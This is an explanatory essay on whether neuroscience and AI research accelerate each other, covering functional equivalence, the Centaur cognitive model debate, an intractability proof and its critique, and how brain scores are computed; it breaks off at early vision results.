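# Can neuroscience and AI research speed each other up, and would engineered AGI be a detour?

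## What the two fields study and what could pass between them

Neuroscience studies what the cells of nervous systems do, how they connect, and how their joint activity gives rise to perception, memory and movement. Artificial intelligence (AI) research builds machines that do things people use intelligence to do. The fields share an origin. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell, or neuron, as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices could calculate. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine made of simplified neurons, learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. The networks behind today's AI descend from both.

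Researchers disagree about whether the two fields can still speed each other up. "NeuroAI" is the name for research that uses artificial neural networks to study the brain, or knowledge of the brain to build AI. Its advocates think each field helps the other, and The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, an essay from a neuroscience news site, says the two have benefited about equally. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), Ankit Patel of Baylor College of Medicine said that building powerful models no longer takes insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power, and that grant reviewers should be skeptical of anyone who promises otherwise. James DiCarlo, who studies vision, warned at the same workshop that brain science departments that do not embrace AI engineering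 may be left behind. Both could be right, since Patel was talking about what AI needs and DiCarlo about what neuroscience needs.

The deeper disagreement is about what kind of thing the successful networks are. Their builders wanted them to work and mostly did not care whether they resembled a brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, calls them engineering tools that reflect neither brain anatomy nor the pressures of evolution. If so, neuroscientists may learn little from them, and engineered AGI may be a detour. Engineered AGI here means artificial general intelligence that engineers reach by optimising performance, without requiring it to work as a brain does.

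### Artificial and biological neurons

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function that chains together many copies of a small one. The small function, called a unit or artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias, b), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

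A common choice of f returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1, the total is 0.7 and so is the output. If the second weight were −2.4 instead, the total would be −0.3 and the output would be zero.

Engineers arrange the units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In a network that sorts photographs, the first inputs are the brightnesses of pixels and the last outputs are scores for labels such as "cat" and "dog". Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything more.

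The weights usually start out random. In the simplest kind of training, the network receives an example, its output goes up against the right answer, and a formula turns the mismatch into one number, the loss L. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how much L would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts at the output, where the effect of a weight is easy to see, and moves back one layer at a time, reusing at each layer what it has already computed for the layer after. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

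new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. For a language model the "right answer" is simply the next word of a text, and training repeats the cycle over an enormous quantity of text. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the method influential in 1986, and it did not come directly from neuroscience, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). This matters because, as *The New Associationism* (2026) points out, the recent successes belong to many-layered networks trained with backpropagation and not to neural networks in general. The ingredient that made the networks powerful is the one with the weakest claim to a biological pedigree.

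A biological neuron is a living cell that fires a spike, a sharp pulse of electricity, when its inputs push it far enough. The spike runs down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end it releases molecules called neurotransmitters across a narrow gap, the synapse, and these make the next cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

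Neurons also come in many types. A typical neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, whereas an artificial unit can excite some and inhibit others. Slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators diffuse across whole brain regions and change how circuits behave over seconds to minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that nobody would know where to put that in a neural network. According to the magazine, an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one real neuron.

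Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. A synapse can change only in response to the activity of the two cells it joins and any chemical signals that reach it. To correct a weight in an early layer, backpropagation uses the values of the weights in all the later layers, which a synapse has no known way to access. For this reason, Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, judge exact backpropagation implausible in a brain. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, concludes the same about the standard algorithms. The brain might still approximate backpropagation using only local information.

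Some popular contrasts between brains and artificial networks are weaker than they sound. The historian Matthew Cobb calls the McCulloch and Pitts picture "complete rubbish", because their 1943 neuron could signal only yes or no. He gives the example of a maggot's stretch-sensing neuron, which signals an amount by firing faster the more the body stretches. This is a good objection to the 1943 neuron, but the units in a modern network output graded numbers, which modellers commonly read as firing rates.

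To judge which of the remaining differences matter, Whittington and Dorrell separate the details that limit which procedures a brain could use from those that only keep it running. The chemistry of silicon is a detail of the second kind, since a computer needs it but it doesn't determine which program runs. Their short list of limiting details includes that firing rates cannot fall below zero and that spikes use energy. They suspect that spiking itself, ion channels and the branching shape of cells play a lesser role in most known cases, but concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated".

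By contrast, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, put neuromodulators and sparse spiking among the main things AI should copy. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Whittington and Dorrell are asking what procedure a brain runs once it has learned, whereas Zador and colleagues want machines that keep learning and use little power. A biological detail could be irrelevant to how a brain recognises a face and still matter a great deal to how it learned to, or to how it does so on 20 watts.

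### What neuroscientists can record

Anyone who wants to compare a network with a brain needs measurements of the brain, and every method gives up something.

Fine electrodes next to a neuron pick up single spikes with millisecond timing. The modern version, a silicon probe called Neuropixels, lets researchers record from thousands of neurons at once across several brain areas. Calcium imaging works because calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. Researchers give the cells a protein that glows when calcium is present and film them through a microscope. They can tell individual cells apart in large populations, but the glow fades slowly and blurs spikes that come close together.

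Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery. It tracks blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active. It measures this in cubes of tissue a few millimetres wide or less, and one cube can hold hundreds of thousands of neurons.

So the fine-grained data come mostly from animals, while the data on human language come mostly from methods that average over large numbers of cells. Patients with electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment are a valuable exception.

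A connectome maps the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, but does not record their activity. The fruit fly's has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A researcher with access to an artificial network already has the equivalent map, and can read every weight and every unit's activity, rerun a trial exactly, or delete a unit and see what stops working. Yet this complete access has not quickly led to understanding. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* warns neuroscientists that ChatGPT's workings remain obscure even though every connection in it is known.

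### Marr's three levels

Much of the argument about what researchers can learn from networks is really about levels of explanation. The standard scheme comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose 1982 book distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (the implementation level).

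A fly keeps track of which way it is facing. The problem is to find its current heading, and one procedure is to start from the last known heading and add each turn. In the fly, a set of neurons in a region called the central complex implements this procedure. An electronic gyroscope solves the same problem by the same procedure in silicon, so someone who studied it would learn something true about how the fly does it. A magnetic compass also solves the problem, but it uses the Earth's magnetic field instead of adding up turns. Studying it would teach someone about the problem but mislead them about the fly's procedure.

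On many tasks, an artificial network plainly solves the same problem as the brain, though nobody seriously proposes that it matches the brain at the level of implementation. The dispute is over the level in between, which is the procedure used to solve the problem. Skeptics suspect that engineered networks are only functional equivalents of the brain, meaning that they match its inputs and outputs but not necessarily what happens inside.

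The levels also help explain why the two fields have trouble using each other's findings. *Crossing the Cleft*, by Chance, Aimone and colleagues, recasts them as three questions: what is it, how does it work, and what does it do? Funders of neuroscience want targets for treating disease, so the field tends to focus on the brain's parts. AI research rewards better scores on tasks, so it tends to focus on function. An engineer therefore can't readily use the discovery of a new type of inhibitory cell until somebody explains what the cell is for. Likewise, an engineer's general account of inhibition gives an experimenter little to test without some idea of which cells might carry it out.

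### Five routes from one field to the other

Help can travel between the fields in at least five ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A network can serve as a hypothesis about the brain. Decades of anatomy had mapped the connections between visual areas in monkeys without explaining how those areas process what the animal sees. Around 2013 DiCarlo's group used AI engineering tools to set the unknown values in models of the visual system so that the models could recognise objects. The result was a task-optimised network, which researchers train on a task and only afterwards compare with a brain. Toneva objects to treating networks of this general kind, especially language models, as finished theories. Researchers choose the mechanism in a traditional model and then test it, but nobody chose the mechanisms in a pretrained network, and often nobody knows what they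 are. Toneva would study such a network the way biologists study a mouse or a fruit fly, as a "model organism" whose workings they must first figure out.

The two fields can exchange ideas and methods without exchanging models. Researchers based the layered design of convolutional networks on work on the visual cortex, and neuroscientists drew on reinforcement learning, the theory of learning by reward, for an account of what dopamine neurons signal. Researchers studying how an artificial network works often disable parts of it, a technique with a long history in brain research.

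AI also gives neuroscience tools. DeepLabCut, a program that tracks an animal's movements automatically, saves researchers much tedious work, though it contains no theory of the brain. The Transmitter notes that people often leave such tools out of "NeuroAI" because they help neuroscience only in the way AI helps every other science. That is a reasonable way to define a research field, but the tools still belong in an account of what speeds neuroscience up.

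A brain foundation model is a large network that researchers train directly on recordings from many brains to predict their activity. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduces one from Meta that uses more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people and predicts responses to new sights and sounds. Brain data could also help AI research. Patel suggested to the National Academies workshop that large collections of stimuli and the neural responses to them might help to pretrain vision systems.

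Finally, AI systems can do research by reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, writing analysis code and proving theorems. They don't have to resemble a brain to be useful to neuroscientists, so the objection that AI and brains use different mechanisms applies least to this route. But this route is also the most limited by the pace of laboratory work, since training a mouse takes as long as it did before.

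### What would count as acceleration, and as a detour

One field accelerates another when it brings the other to a stated result sooner than that field would have got there alone. Knowing where an idea came from is therefore not enough to show acceleration, because we also need to know when the field would have found it otherwise. If engineers took a trick from the brain that they would have found by trial and error a year later, borrowing it saved them a year.

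The two fields also tend to count different things as a result. Neuroscience has historically looked for causal explanations and machine learning for systems that predict, though The Transmitter's *Trading places* finds that each is now adopting the other's methods. A model that forecasts brain activity more accurately than any before it is a result if the goal is prediction, but may be only the start of one if the goal is explanation. Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, compares prediction without understanding to epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the planets' motion without understanding it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues more generally that science needs prediction but also needs more than prediction. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that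 several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on brain foundation models while colleagues argue over whether such models will explain anything.

"Detour" also needs careful definition, because a route is a detour only if a shorter route to the same destination exists. People who use the word have at least three destinations in mind.

One is general intelligence itself, in which case the claim is that engineers would reach AGI sooner by working from the brain. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, commits over $1 billion over the coming decade to brain-inspired designs. Zador and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that scaling up current methods may well keep producing gains, and present their programme as a source of the designs that will be needed when the present approach stalls, whether that takes three years or fifteen.

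Another destination is an understanding of the brain. The claim is then that engineered AGI is a detour because work on it advances neuroscience more slowly than direct study would, or not at all. The blog essay *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* argues the opposite by analogy with flight: people build machines that work, improve them and the theory together, and eventually have a theory good enough to explain how animals fly. Understanding the brain is a separate goal from AGI even for someone who wants to copy the brain. The title of another essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, states the difference strongly.

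The last goal is a machine that works like a brain internally as well as behaving like one. The most complete version is whole brain emulation, which means running a particular brain's processes on a computer in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The roadmap by Zador and colleagues goes partway toward this. They think a coarse-grained copy of the mouse brain, which has roughly 70 million neurons, is feasible within five years, and they estimate ten years for a primate version and twenty for a functional digital twin of the human brain. A language model that passes every examination brings this goal no closer unless it can help with the copying.

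## The argument that engineering yields only a functional equivalent

The argument that engineered networks are only functional equivalents of the brain runs as follows:

1. Deep learning selects for output, since training favours any weights that lower the loss.
2. Many procedures give the same output.
3. So a network's success at a task does not show that training has found the brain's procedure for it.
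4. So the network cannot explain how the brain does the task.

The first two steps are hard to deny, although some researchers think that hard tasks leave few procedures to choose from (the contravariance principle). The third step follows from them, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Success at a task may be poor evidence that a network works like a brain, but it isn't evidence that the network works differently, and other evidence might show which is true. To conclude "cannot explain", a skeptic has to add either that no other evidence could help or that the procedures are different.

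The second step comes from philosophy. In 1960 Hilary Putnam proposed that a mental state such as pain is defined by how it relates to inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever the system is made of. This view, called functionalism, implies that physically very different systems could have the same mental state, which is known as multiple realisability. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) points out that both the procedure and its physical implementation can vary. A system can sort a list by repeatedly swapping out-of-order neighbours, or by inserting each new item into its place among those already sorted. Either procedure could run on a brain, a computer or an arrangement of water pipes. With A possible procedures and I ways to build each one, up to A × I theories fit the same behaviour.

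Functionalism encouraged AI researchers because it suggested that a program could have everything that matters about a mind. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), its more radical followers held that a program explained a person if it produced the same outputs from the same inputs. This is weak equivalence, whereas strong equivalence also requires the same internal procedure. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who pressed this distinction, saw a problem at both extremes, because a model with no restrictions could be any computer program and one with every possible restriction would be a whole human being. Antonio Lieto, one of Da Pelo's co-authors, therefore places models on a scale from functional to structural, with useful models somewhere in between. At the functional end a model only reproduces behaviour, and at the structural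 end its parts and processes correspond to those of the natural system.

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, whose 2023 paper van Rooij and colleagues draw on, apply the point to inferences from networks to brains. If a network worked like the brain, it would behave like a person, but a network that behaves like a person may work differently. Concluding from its behavior that it works like the brain is the same mistake as concluding from a wet street that it has rained.

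### Two machines that add

Suppose two sealed machines add two-digit numbers. One works column by column, as children learn at school. For 27 + 58, it adds 7 and 8, writes down 5 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, giving 85. The other has a table with 10,000 entries, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and looks up the entry for 27 and 58. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the machines apart, however many sums they try.

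Timing the two machines would help tell them apart. If carrying takes time, the column machine will be slower on 27 + 58 than on 21 + 58, while the table machine will take the same time on both. Errors reveal even more. If the carrying mechanism wears out, the column machine will answer 75 for 27 + 58, and it will get every sum that needs a carry wrong, but no others. A damaged table entry affects only one sum, and the wrong answer may be unrelated to the right one. The column machine could also add 127 + 58 by moving on to a third column, but the table machine has no entry for that sum.

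None of this gives certainty, because a builder could add delays to the table machine to imitate carrying. But the imitation has to become more elaborate with each new kind of measurement, and opening the case would expose it. So the first three steps of the argument rule out inferring the mechanism from the answers alone, but not from the answers combined with timing, errors, responses to unfamiliar inputs, the effects of deliberate damage and an inspection of the internals. For networks, that inspection often means comparing their internal activity with brain recordings, which yields a brain score.

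The job is harder with real data. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) set up a test in which they knew the right answer. They used 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human judgments, in each of which a person picked the odd one out of three photographs. As is common in this research, they fitted a linear transformation to each network's internal representation to best predict the human choices. They also adjusted the randomness of each network's choices to match that of people, who agree with the majority about 68% of the time.

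Avitan and Golan then used one network in place of the human participants to generate artificial choices. They refitted all 20 networks to those choices and checked whether the network that had produced them predicted them best. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The fitting procedure did much better and improved with more data, but its success rate levelled off below 80% even with millions of choices.

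So behaviour can carry a lot of information about what is inside, even when it consists only of picking the odd one out. But the best-fitting network was the wrong one more than a fifth of the time, and some networks tended to fit best even on data they had not produced. This is largely due to the flexible fitting, which makes each network more accurate but also makes the networks harder to tell apart. The simulation was also easier than studying the brain, because the true model was always among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee for the brain.

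### Centaur

Centaur is an ambitious attempt to get from matching behaviour to a theory of the mind. Marcel Binz and colleagues, who published it in 2025, built it by fine-tuning (further training) Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote every experiment as text, so that one prompt contained a participant's whole session, trial by trial. Centaur learned to predict the participant's next choice.

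Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and they cite more evidence than its fit to the training data. Centaur still predicts people's choices when the cover story of an experiment changes. When it plays by itself, it reproduces the spread of strategies found among people. The uncertainty in its predictions tracks how long people take to respond. Its internal activity also predicts fMRI recordings better than the original Llama's does, although the fine-tuning data contained only choices. Response times and brain activity are the kind of evidence that would distinguish the two adding machines, so Binz and colleagues did look at more than the answers.

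Da Pelo and colleagues, whose framework is called LAPITHS, think the inference from Centaur to human cognition still fails. They say researchers commit an "ascription fallacy" when they see a machine produce the same output as people and credit it with whatever explains that output in people. To support this, they tested other language models on the two-step task, which Binz and colleagues had used for both the changed cover story and the brain comparison.

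A player in the two-step task picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. On arrival the player picks one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure drift slowly over time. The task separates two ways of learning. Suppose a rocket makes one of its rarer trips to the other planet and the player finds treasure there. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever was just rewarded, takes the same rocket again. A model-based learner, which uses its knowledge of where the rockets go, switches to the other rocket because that one usually reaches the planet with the treasure. People mix the two strategies. A version with a new cover story replaced the rockets with magic carpets.

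Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models a file describing the rewards in the task, without fine-tuning them. Each model faced 150 rounds with two choices per round, and the researchers asked for every choice 150 times to estimate the probability of each answer. They scored the models by negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better, and a coin toss scores 0.693.

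| Predictor of human choices | Score | Equivalent probability per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the task file | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the task file | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the task file | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the task file | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' model of learning in this task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 53% |
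| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

Centaur did not differ significantly from Llama 4 Maverick (p ≈ 0.095), but it did significantly better than the other four models. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a model can score like a human on this task without following a human-like procedure.

That is probably right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Centaur's probabilities come directly from the model, whereas the others are estimated from repeated answers, and Da Pelo and colleagues call their significance tests approximate. The more serious problem is that the file included the rewards available on the current trial, which no human player knows when choosing. When the researchers removed this information, Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, hardly better than a coin toss. So the experiment shows that a model given the current trial's rewards can score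 nearly as well on this measure as one trained on ten million human choices, but not that ordinary language models can replace Centaur.

The brain comparison has a similar problem. For each participant and brain region, Binz and colleagues fitted a regression from Centaur's internal activity to the fMRI signal and tested it on held-out data. The correlation peaked at about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues instead had general-purpose models predict how active 14 brain regions would be for each choice. The predicted patterns correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1, although the predicted response sizes were far from the measured ones.

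These figures are far higher than 0.37, but they come from an easier test. Some regions may be more active than others throughout the task, and the prompt contained an example of a typical pattern, so a model that copied the example every time might have done well. Centaur's test asked about changes within a single region over the course of the task. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. They are right that a high correlation across regions is a lax test, but Binz and colleagues did not use that test. Da Pelo and colleagues make a better objection when they observe that Centaur's advantage over the original Llama shrinks in the deeper layers, where training on human choices therefore cannot account for much of the match with the brain.

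The evidence from response times is also weaker than it first appears. By Hick's law, people take longer over a choice when they are less sure which option to take. Binz and colleagues found that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for much of the variance in human response times (R² = 0.87, against 0.75 for Llama and 0.77 for specialised cognitive models). Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is only another way of reading the predicted choices. It doesn't measure how long Centaur takes, which depends on the hardware, whereas the stopwatch in the adding example timed the machines themselves.

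Da Pelo and colleagues also graded Centaur's workings against four features of human learning in this task: updating values after each reward, combining those values with knowledge of where the rockets go, remembering a choice until its outcome arrives, and having limited memory. They credited Centaur only with remembering the choice. They gave it 0.17 out of 1 for structure and 0.96 for matching human performance.

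The structural grade is too hasty. It rests on the claims that Centaur does not update values, because its weights stay fixed during the task, and that it does not use knowledge of the rockets, because it has no explicit representation of where they lead. But a network can keep running estimates in its activity without changing its weights, so Centaur's procedure can't be inferred from its architecture alone, any more than from its behaviour. Researchers would have to look inside Centaur to find out whether it keeps such estimates.

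Centaur could be useful even if its procedure is nothing like ours. It predicts people's choices in this task better than the learning model that psychologists designed for it, so those choices must contain regularities that the psychologists' model misses. Researchers can then look for those regularities.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The argument so far assumes that engineers can match human outputs. Van Rooij and colleagues reject that assumption and offer a mathematical proof against it.

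They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. Ingenia can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviours, and the examples contain no errors. Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet. A suitable program exists and fits in the available memory. The target is also extremely modest. With some non-negligible probability, Ingenia must find a program that picks a behaviour people might show slightly more often than chance would. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set that people might show in situation s, the program A has to satisfy

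Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n measures the length of a description of the situation, and ε(n) is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. With two possible behaviours, one of them human, and with n = 100 and d = 2, being right 50.01% of the time would do.

Their theorem is that no tractable method can achieve this. A method is tractable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

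The proof works by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem starts with samples of strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but not necessarily quick to find.

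Suppose that Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Anyone could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best program beat chance, the answer would be "perfect", and otherwise "chance". Repeating this enough times would make the answer reliable. A tractable learning method would therefore give a tractable solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so the method cannot exist if Perfect-vs-Chance has no tractable solution.

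Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only under lenient testing. They say the same of systems that model a single broad capacity, such as language or perception, and that scientists who treat such systems as models of the mind will get a distorted picture of it.

The step that feeds samples to the learning method requires a method that works on every distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. But human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. A record of people playing chess, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess. A method could work on human behaviour and fail on the distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, in which case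 the proof does not reach a contradiction.

Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The proof would then show that no tractable method can learn to classify the photographs, but neural networks have been learning to do so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

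The proof might be repaired by arguing that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases, since people can follow algorithms and some algorithms scramble their input in ways that no learner could undo. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the intermediate steps may become data to learn from. If somebody hides those steps, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, like predicting messages written in a code whose key is secret. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", and would have to account for real learning methods having built-in biases that suit some kinds of data.

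Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn, not that it is tractable. This gap in the proof seems decisive against the theorem as a result about AI. The theorem remains a result about learning arbitrary distributions, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can efficiently learn everything.

The theorem also depends on the unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no tractable solution. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, takes time exponential in the number of values. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n)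 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, based on an algorithm that a Claude model found. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed but is not polynomial.

The theorem assumes only that polynomial methods do not exist, and the refutation does not disprove that. Whether the assumption is true is essentially the P versus NP problem, which remains open. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), nobody had even a viable approach to it in June, before the refutation. The refutation does weaken van Rooij and colleagues' accompanying claim that scaling up to human-level situations would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness never guaranteed that, and it is now harder to assume because 3-SAT turns out not to need exponential time.

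### Aeroplanes and birds

Da Pelo and colleagues illustrate the skeptical view with the aeroplane. It flies by "mechanisms entirely different from those of a bird", so in their view it cannot explain how birds fly. But "entirely different" is an overstatement. A gliding albatross and a glider both stay up because their wings push air downward, and the same equations for lift and drag apply to both. Birds and aeroplanes differ mainly in how they produce thrust.

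Biology and engineering also helped each other in the history of flight. Otto Lilienthal studied birds' wings before building his gliders in the 1890s. Engineers then developed the theory of wings and propellers for aircraft, and zoologists adopted it. In 1968 Colin Pennycuick used helicopter theory to estimate how much power a pigeon needs at different speeds, and trained pigeons to fly in a wind tunnel, an engineering instrument. According to this theory, flight takes more power at low and high speeds than at middling ones, which helps to explain why large birds cannot hover for long and why migrating birds do best at particular speeds.

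The borrowed theory, the standard analysis of steady airflow, underestimates the lift that many flapping insects produce. In the 1990s, biologists traced much of the missing lift to a vortex along the front edge of the wing. Engineers already knew of a similar vortex on delta-winged aircraft.

So the analogy supports the idea that engineering can feed back into biology, and suggests that the feedback will mostly be general theory and instruments. Engineers had strong reasons to develop these, and biologists could then apply them to animals. The aeroplane itself was never much use as a model of a bird. An important difference is that everybody knew in advance that air obeys the same laws around feathers as around aluminium, whereas nobody knows whether learning in brains and artificial networks obeys common laws to anything like the same extent.

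### Who holds the strong claim

Few skeptics deny that engineered networks can contribute anything to neuroscience. Kirkpatrick (2025) comes close in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, arguing that current AI models cannot bridge the gap between neuroscience and AI without a new computing paradigm. One reason Kirkpatrick gives is that neurons do more than transistors. But that is a difference in physical parts, and systems with different parts can follow the same procedure.

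Van Rooij and colleagues are just as severe about engineered systems, which they consider a theoretical dead end for cognitive science. They object to "makeism", the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it, but they still accept computation as a way to study the mind. They would keep computer simulations that test whether a proposed mechanism could work, and they would use complexity theory to rule out theories that require the brain to do impossible amounts of computing. Their case against engineered networks depends heavily on the theorem, so Guerzhoy's objection removes much of its support. The general point about multiple realisability still holds, but on its own it supports the argument only as far as step 3.

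Da Pelo and colleagues make a weaker claim. They deny that purely functional models explain anything about the mind, but they treat the difference between functional and structural models as one of degree. They say only that the evidence does not yet make Centaur a plausible model of human decisions, and they want tests under human-like constraints, such as limited memory and learning during the task. Bowers et al. criticise deep networks as models of human vision but expect them to play an important role in modelling it. They object to how researchers evaluate the match between networks and human vision, to the neglect of other kinds of model, and to hype. They are asking for better experiments on networks, so it would be odd to cite them as showing that networks are useless to neuroscience.

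On the other side, Infinite Faculty's *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that AI has lessons for the study of the mind, such as that the scale and richness of learning experiences matter. This lesson is about the conditions under which an ability develops, so it could hold for both brains and networks even if they end up using different procedures.

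## How well engineered networks predict brain activity

For more than a decade, neuroscientists have used brain scores to measure how well the internal activity of engineered networks predicts recorded brain activity. On some data, the best networks now predict a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain does. The significance of this result depends heavily on how researchers calculate the score.

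### Calculating a brain score

Researchers show the same stimuli, say a few thousand photographs, to a network and to an animal or person. For each photograph they record a response at every neuron, electrode or fMRI cube, and they read off the activity of the units in one layer of the network. Units do not pair up with neurons, so the researchers fit a linear map, which predicts each recorded response as a weighted sum of the activities z₁ to zₚ of the layer's p units:

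predicted response = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ + b

Neuroscientists call the network and its map together an encoding model. A layer may have more units than there are photographs, and with that many weights to adjust, a map could reproduce any set of responses exactly, noise included. Researchers guard against this in two ways. They usually fit the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

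sum of (recorded − predicted)² + α × sum of w²

They also test the finished map on photographs they held back. The raw score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses across those photographs.

A raw score is hard to interpret because a neuron does not respond in the same way every time it is shown the same picture, and no model that sees only the picture can predict the difference. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variability. If σₛ² is the variance of the reproducible part of the response, σₙ² is the variance of the noise, and the researchers average over n showings of each picture, then

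ceiling = √(σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₙ²/n))

When signal and noise have equal variance, the ceiling is 0.71 for a single showing and 0.89 for an average of four. Nobody can observe the noise-free response, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the common methods. One is to split the showings into two halves, average the responses in each half and correlate the two averages. If the correlation is r, the estimated ceiling is √(2r/(1 + r)), so a correlation of 0.47 gives an estimate of 0.8.

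Suppose a network's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. The network explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in the recordings. Only 0.8², or 64%, of the variance is explainable, so the network explains 36/64, or 56%, of the explainable variance. Some researchers instead report the ratio of the two correlations, 0.6/0.8, which is 75%. Others forget the square root when they estimate the ceiling, treat 0.64 as the highest possible correlation, and get 0.6/0.64, or 94%.

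Two quite different networks can both reach 56%. For example, a neuron's response might depend on an object's shape, texture and size, which vary independently. If shape accounts for 28 of the 64 percentage points of explainable variance, texture for 28 and size for 8, then a network that captures only shape and size explains 36 points, or 56%, and so does one that captures only texture and size. Each network's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.6, but with the other network's predictions at only 0.22.

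A high score therefore shows only that the network contains information about much of what makes the neuron's response vary, at least for stimuli like those tested, and that a weighted sum can extract it. That is enough to predict responses, but it does not establish that the network itself uses the information or arrived at it the way the brain does.

### The first results in vision and language

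The field started with a result from two macaques, reported in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). The team recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects, and 128 sites in V4, an earlier stage that feeds into it. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of animals, cars, chairs and other objects for a tenth of a second each. The objects varied in size, position and angle and appeared against unrelated backgrounds, which made them hard for the computer vision systems of the time to recognise, but not for monkeys.

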